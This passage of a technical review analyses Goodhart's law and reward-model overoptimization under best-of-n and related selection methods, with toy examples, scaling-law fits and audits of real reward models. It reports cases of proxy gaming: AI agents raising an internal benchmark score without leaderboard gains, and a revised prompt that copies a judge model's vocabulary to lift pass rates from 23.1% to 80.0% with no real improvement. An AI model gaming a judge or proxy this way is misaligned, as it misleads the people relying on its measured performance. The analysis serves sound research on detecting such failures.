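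Rewards at 90 degrees are the case closest to an uncorrelated proxy. In a one-step task such as the bit-string task, the cosine of the angle between the two rewards equals their correlation over uniformly random outcomes, so zero correlation means a right angle. Moving straight towards a higher proxy score then has no effect on the true reward until the path meets a wall. After that, the true reward may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how the walls are arranged. With the wall in the flat example, the true reward would fall by 0.87 per unit if its direction lay on the far side of the wall's perpendicular, and rise by the same amount if it lay on the other side.

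In the bit-string task, the path starts from the uniform distribution over strings. It reaches its first wall at an expected proxy of 25.5, when strings with no ones in the first half reach zero probability. At each later wall, the strings with the next lowest proxy score reach zero probability. Strings with equal proxy scores keep equal probabilities, so the target half stays random and the expected target remains 25 all the way to a perfect proxy score.

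If the target is instead −(U − 25)², where U is still the number of ones in the first half, the correlation is again zero and the angle is again 90 degrees. The expected target stays at −12.5 until the first wall, then falls to its minimum of −625, a drop of 0.98 on the rescaled measure. According to the paper, a drop occurs only if the true reward first rises with the proxy and then falls, but here the true reward never rises.

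The paper's guarantees also lose most of their value when the proxy and target are at a right angle. Its early-stopping rule takes an upper limit on this angle and stops the search as soon as any true reward within that limit could start to fall. With a limit of 90 degrees, the rule stops at the first wall. In the bit-string task, it would stop the search when the proxy reached 25.5, although continuing to 50 would not harm the target. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

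### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that a proxy has fallen to Goodhart's law may be making any of three claims:

- The proxy has stopped being informative, so among high-scoring candidates the score no longer helps to predict the target.
- The target has ended below what a random draw gives.
- The target has ended below its starting value.

None of these implies either of the others, as four earlier examples show.

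| Example | Proxy stops being informative | Target ends below a random draw | Target ends below its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-string task, random search | No, it never was | No (25 against 25) | No starting value |
| Small exponential error | Yes | No (0.99 against 0.5) | No starting value |
| V = −U², best of 1,000 | No | Yes (−10.6 against −1) | No starting value |
| Bit-string task, local search from a perfect target half, ties accepted | No, it never was | No (25 against 25) | Yes (25 against 50) |

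*The three claims applied to four cases.*

Checking whether a proxy is still informative requires measuring the target at several high proxy scores. Comparing the result's target value with that of a random draw requires a sample from the base distribution, and checking whether the target has fallen since the search began requires having measured it beforehand.

Karwowski and colleagues instead measure the drop from the target's highest value during optimization to its final value. In the example with good and bad candidates and a power-law error, the expected target falls far below its peak but still ends slightly above its value for a random draw.

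## Best-of-n selection with learned reward models

Best-of-n sampling from a language model is random search. The model's distribution of answers to a prompt is the base distribution, a reward model's score is the proxy, and the target is whatever the developer wants from the answer, such as a program that works. The toy results therefore carry over without any change of optimiser, but experimenters still have to measure how the score relates to quality.

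Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so its gains depend on how reward scores relate to correctness within each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores all answers to easy questions high and all answers to hard questions low, with random differences between answers to the same question. Its scores correlate with correctness over a whole test set, but they are independent of correctness within each question, so best-of-n does no better than choosing an answer at random.

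### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

The estimator that OpenAI recommends weights each answer in a pool of N by its chance of having the highest score in a random group of n. Suppose a pool contains four answers that are wrong, right, right and wrong, in order of increasing score. Of the six possible pairs, the lowest answer wins none and the others win one, two and three, so the expected correctness for n = 2 is (1 + 2)/6, or 0.5, the same as for a single draw. For n = 3, only the top two answers can win, with weights 1/4 and 3/4, and expected correctness falls to 0.25. For n = 4, it is zero. When answers tie, Gui and colleagues give each one the average target value of the tied answers, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

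The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, but it gets noisier as n approaches N. With 256 answers and n = 64, the top answer has a quarter of the weight, and the estimate is about as precise as an average of seven independent measurements. At n = 256, the estimate depends on a single answer. Experimenters reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of prompts.

### WebGPT and the gold-model experiments

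An early large test was OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The researchers first trained it to imitate people doing the task, then sampled several answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred the results to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. According to OpenAI, best-of-4 already gave a significant improvement, and best-of-64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning.

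A proxy that is positively correlated with the target should behave this way under mild selection. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, whereas in tasks such as summarisation OpenAI could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also confounded because, as OpenAI points out, a model that makes 64 attempts visits many more websites.

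Tracing a decline takes far more target measurements than human judges can supply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. The gold model's preferences supplied the training data for the proxy reward models, and its scores measured the target. For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in gold score with

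gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and both change smoothly with its size. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the gain falls very slowly. If the gold score peaked at 100 draws, then under the formula it would lose 8% of its gain by 1,000 draws, about a quarter by 10,000, and all of it by about five million.

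A toy model gives nearly the same formula. Suppose the proxy is a standard normal variable and the average target at score u is au − bu². The highest of n draws is roughly √(2 ln n), which is close to √2·d when n is large, so the expected target has one term that grows with d and another that falls with d². If a, the covariance between proxy and target, is zero, only the falling term remains and the target declines from the start, as in the earlier example where V = −U².

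The good fit doesn't show that the relationship has this form. An error that varies more among bad answers could also bend the curve downwards, as could a heavy-tailed independent error, at least over a limited range. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of two reward models give little support to the heavy-tailed explanation. An independent normal error would produce no decline. Within the range that the experiments covered, the good fit does rule out a sudden collapse of the kind caused by one disastrous candidate in 1,000. The formula can't hold for every n if the target has a minimum, because the values it gives fall without limit.

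Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to decline from it. They described reinforcement learning with a different formula, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this formula on methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, had a similar error, so it may not be possible to distinguish the two formulas with data of this kind.

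Another limitation of the gold-model design is that any mistake the gold model makes counts as part of the target. The experiments therefore measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model, not from human judgments.

More training data raises the peak, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons and recorded the best gold-score gain at any n up to 8,192. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. The square root fit explained 99.2% of the variance, but the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the main support for the square root is the paper's theory. The square root would also follow from the normal model if the number of draws a proxy can usefully support grew as a power of the amount of data.

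A better proxy may delay the decline without preventing it. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, with a bounded target and a very heavy-tailed independent error, raising the correlation between proxy and target from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32. The decline after the peak was smaller but still occurred.

### Which shapes are possible

The main theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* covers selection methods, including best-of-n, in which more pressure steadily shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. Under these methods, the expected value of any bounded target has at most one turning point as pressure increases. A corollary predicts which of the paper's four patterns will occur from the slope of T(p) at the two ends of the range, where T(p) is the average target at proxy percentile p.

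| Slope of T(p) at the lowest scores | Slope of T(p) at the highest scores | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or upward | Zero or upward | Steady improvement |
| Upward | Downward | Improvement, then decline |
| Downward | Upward | Decline, then improvement |
| Zero or downward | Zero or downward | Immediate decline |

*The conditions for the four patterns.*

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the target is 1 for candidates between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for those in the top thousandth, and 0 for all others. The expected target under best-of-n is

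0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

This is 0.40 for one draw, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for 45 and 0.63 for 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. It is safer to rely on Gui and colleagues' theorem, under which the curve can have as many turning points as T(p).

The table can also mislead when the peak comes very early. If T(p) = p(1 − p), T slopes upward at the lowest scores and downward at the highest, so according to the table the expected target should rise and then fall. The expected target is n/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which equals 1/6 for both one and two draws and falls from then on. The formula peaks between n = 1 and n = 2, but a search must use a whole number of draws, so the improvement never appears. The expected target is the same for one draw and two because the target has zero covariance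 with the proxy's percentile, as in the example where V = −U².

The paper analyzes soft best-of-n, which draws a pool of answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the answer's proxy percentile. A higher λ means stronger selection. When the pool is large, the rate at which the expected target changes with λ equals the covariance between target and percentile among the answers selected at that λ. If the covariance is zero over the base distribution, the first small increase in λ has no effect. If it is positive, selection raises the expected target until the distribution has changed so much that proxy and target are no longer correlated, which is where the expected target peaks.

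The HedgeTune method uses these conditions to find the best n or λ from a sample of answers with known target values. Because it assumes a single peak, it could select three draws in the example with two turning points and miss the larger gains available beyond 1,000.

The researchers tested it in two ways. They first generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the target equal to the proxy score, except among the highest scorers, where the target fell as the score rose. Best-of-n improved and then declined as n grew. When the reversal was confined to the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft selection beat best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 draws onwards. The researchers built this change in regime into the test, much as Wahi built overrated rare outputs into a finite model.

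In the other test, researchers trained small proxies with 44 million parameters on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased, and stopping at the peak or softening the selection preserved the gain. The proxies were weak by design, so the test shows that learned errors can cause a decline but not how often they do so in stronger reward models.

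### An audit of the highest-scoring answers

Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in existing reward models by checking whether the answers a model ranks highest are correct more often than average. For each prompt's pool of 32 answers, they subtracted the share of all 32 that are correct from the share of the top four that are correct. They called the average of this difference over prompts the tail excess. If score and correctness are independent within each prompt, the tail excess is zero, apart from sampling noise. A negative value means that the top answers are correct less often than randomly picked ones.

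The data came from PPE, a public collection of answers to problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Four language models wrote the answers, 32 for each of about 500 prompts per task, and automatic checks determined which were correct. The audit covered 13 reward models on all five tasks, and the tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

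| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Correctness lost between best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

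*The six combinations with a negative tail excess.*

These are the closest examples in this section to real proxies with no overall information. Random scores would achieve a rank accuracy of 0.5, and four of the six models are within 0.04 of that. If their scores had been independent of correctness, best-of-32 would have matched a random draw, but Nemotron, at 0.477, lost nearly eight percentage points. So weak overall ranking can occur alongside a real loss among the highest-scored programs, as in the toy examples with zero correlation. Starling is a plainer case because it tended to rank wrong programs above right ones throughout.

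The averages also hide differences between the models that wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. It looked almost uninformative overall because it was useful on one group and harmful on another. For the other five reward models, the sign of the tail excess also depended on which model wrote the programs, so the same proxy can be safe with one base distribution and harmful with another.

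The wrong programs ranked near the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to parse without errors and to include documentation. An error that favours polished but faulty work would fit this pattern. Such an error would depend on the kind of answer, contrary to the independent-error model. But the comparison is only descriptive, so it doesn't show that the reward models responded to length or polish, and 32 answers per prompt are too few to measure the shape of the error's tail.

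A more controlled experiment varied the reward models' input. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school-level ones, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the eight curves, one per reward model and problem set, had a statistically supported decline. When they received only the answer, the only such decline was for the Tulu-3 8B reward model on the competition problems, where performance peaked at four draws and had fallen six percentage points by 256.

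Replacing the question with a placeholder, or with a question that belonged to another answer, produced no supported decline, which counts against the missing question as the cause of the answer-only failure. The cause may have been a change of format, since the answer-only condition also moved the answer into the user's turn of the conversation. With mismatched questions, another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, still had a rank accuracy of 0.639, but its top 1% of answers were only half a percentage point better than average. Its highest scores may have become uninformative, as happens with heavy-tailed errors, but an ordinary loss of information could produce the same figure.

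The audit leads to a rule for choosing n. Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half and computed the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they capped n at the value up to 32 that had worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept n at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. Compared with always using 32 draws, the rule raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points over the 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six with a negative tail excess. Soft best-of-n, tuned on the same half, gained 0.68 and 9.2 points, so the rule had no clear advantage over it.

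The tail excess was also not clearly better than rank accuracy at predicting where a cap would help. The tail excess scored 0.983 and rank accuracy scored 0.972, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the difference is well within the margin of error. In theory, a reward model can rank well overall and still fail disastrously in the top percentile, but nearly all the failures in this collection came from reward models that ranked badly in general.

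### Adjusting selection to the scores alone

Both HedgeTune and the audit require target values for a sample of answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the proxy scores. For each prompt, it estimates how crowded the scores are near their maximum, and selects more cautiously when they are crowded.

They call a score distribution "heavy-tailed" when many answers score close to the maximum, which is different from having heavy-tailed errors. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a fraction x^(1/κ) of answers falls within x of the maximum. With κ = 10, half of all answers score above 0.999. With κ = 0.1, only one in 1,000 scores above 0.5. The unlimited errors that cause the trouble in Thomas and Kwa's theorem can't occur on this scale.

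The method picks an answer at random, with weights that depend on κ. When κ is small, the weight is close to e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and a lower λ makes selection stronger. When κ is large, the weight is close to 1 + r/λ. At λ = 0.1, the method is about 22,000 times as likely to pick an answer with the top score of 1 as one that scores zero under the exponential weights, and 11 times as likely under the linear weights.

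Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 draws on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of multiple-choice questions, using three small language models and four reward models. In typical cases, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while the linear rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and maintained it. The pattern was similar when another reward model supplied the target.

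These declines on mathematics did not appear in Gui and colleagues' question-and-answer tests, which used one of the same problem sets. The studies used different language models, reward models and maximum values of n, any of which could explain the disagreement.

The targets U² and −U² have the same proxy, so any rule based only on proxy scores must treat them alike, even though strong selection raises the first and lowers the second. Best-of-Tails can therefore work only where crowded scores also happen to be unreliable. In Gui and colleagues' data, a simple measure of the spread of high scores was no better than chance at predicting where a cap would help, but the data lacked the information needed to test Best-of-Tails itself.

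### Gains in the proxy that left the target unchanged

None of these experiments shows pure decoupling, in which the proxy rises while the target stays the same. A close case comes from a different kind of search. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that, without human help, improved a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public reasoning competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents changed the training data or method and tested the result on an internal set of problems. The competition's leaderboard was the external target.

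| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

*Scores by round in the A-Evolve-Training campaign.*

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation problems, the model's weakest area, and raised the internal score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by nine points and the leaderboard score by one. The agents then gave equation problems less weight in training. The internal score in that area fell, but the leaderboard score did not. In the last round, the system looked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and it achieved its best leaderboard result with a lower internal score than before.

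Within the equation problems, this looks like the bit-string task, since moving the proxy in either direction didn't change the target. But the agents chose their changes deliberately rather than at random, and the results of one round determined what they tried in the next, so there was no fixed base distribution and the proof for independent quantities doesn't apply. The internal score as a whole was also an informative proxy, since it tracked the leaderboard well at first.

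Several explanations fit the numbers. The agents may have overfitted to the internal test problems, or taught the model a real skill that the leaderboard hardly measures. Losses elsewhere may have offset gains on equations. The leaderboard score may also have been nearing a ceiling, since the best human entry scored only 0.87. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding rests on one campaign that nobody has repeated.

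Wahi reports a similar case in which the search revised a prompt. The system looked for defects, and a language model judged its explanations. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The cause is clearer here than in the competition because the revised wording could be inspected, but a single incident can't show how common such revisions are.
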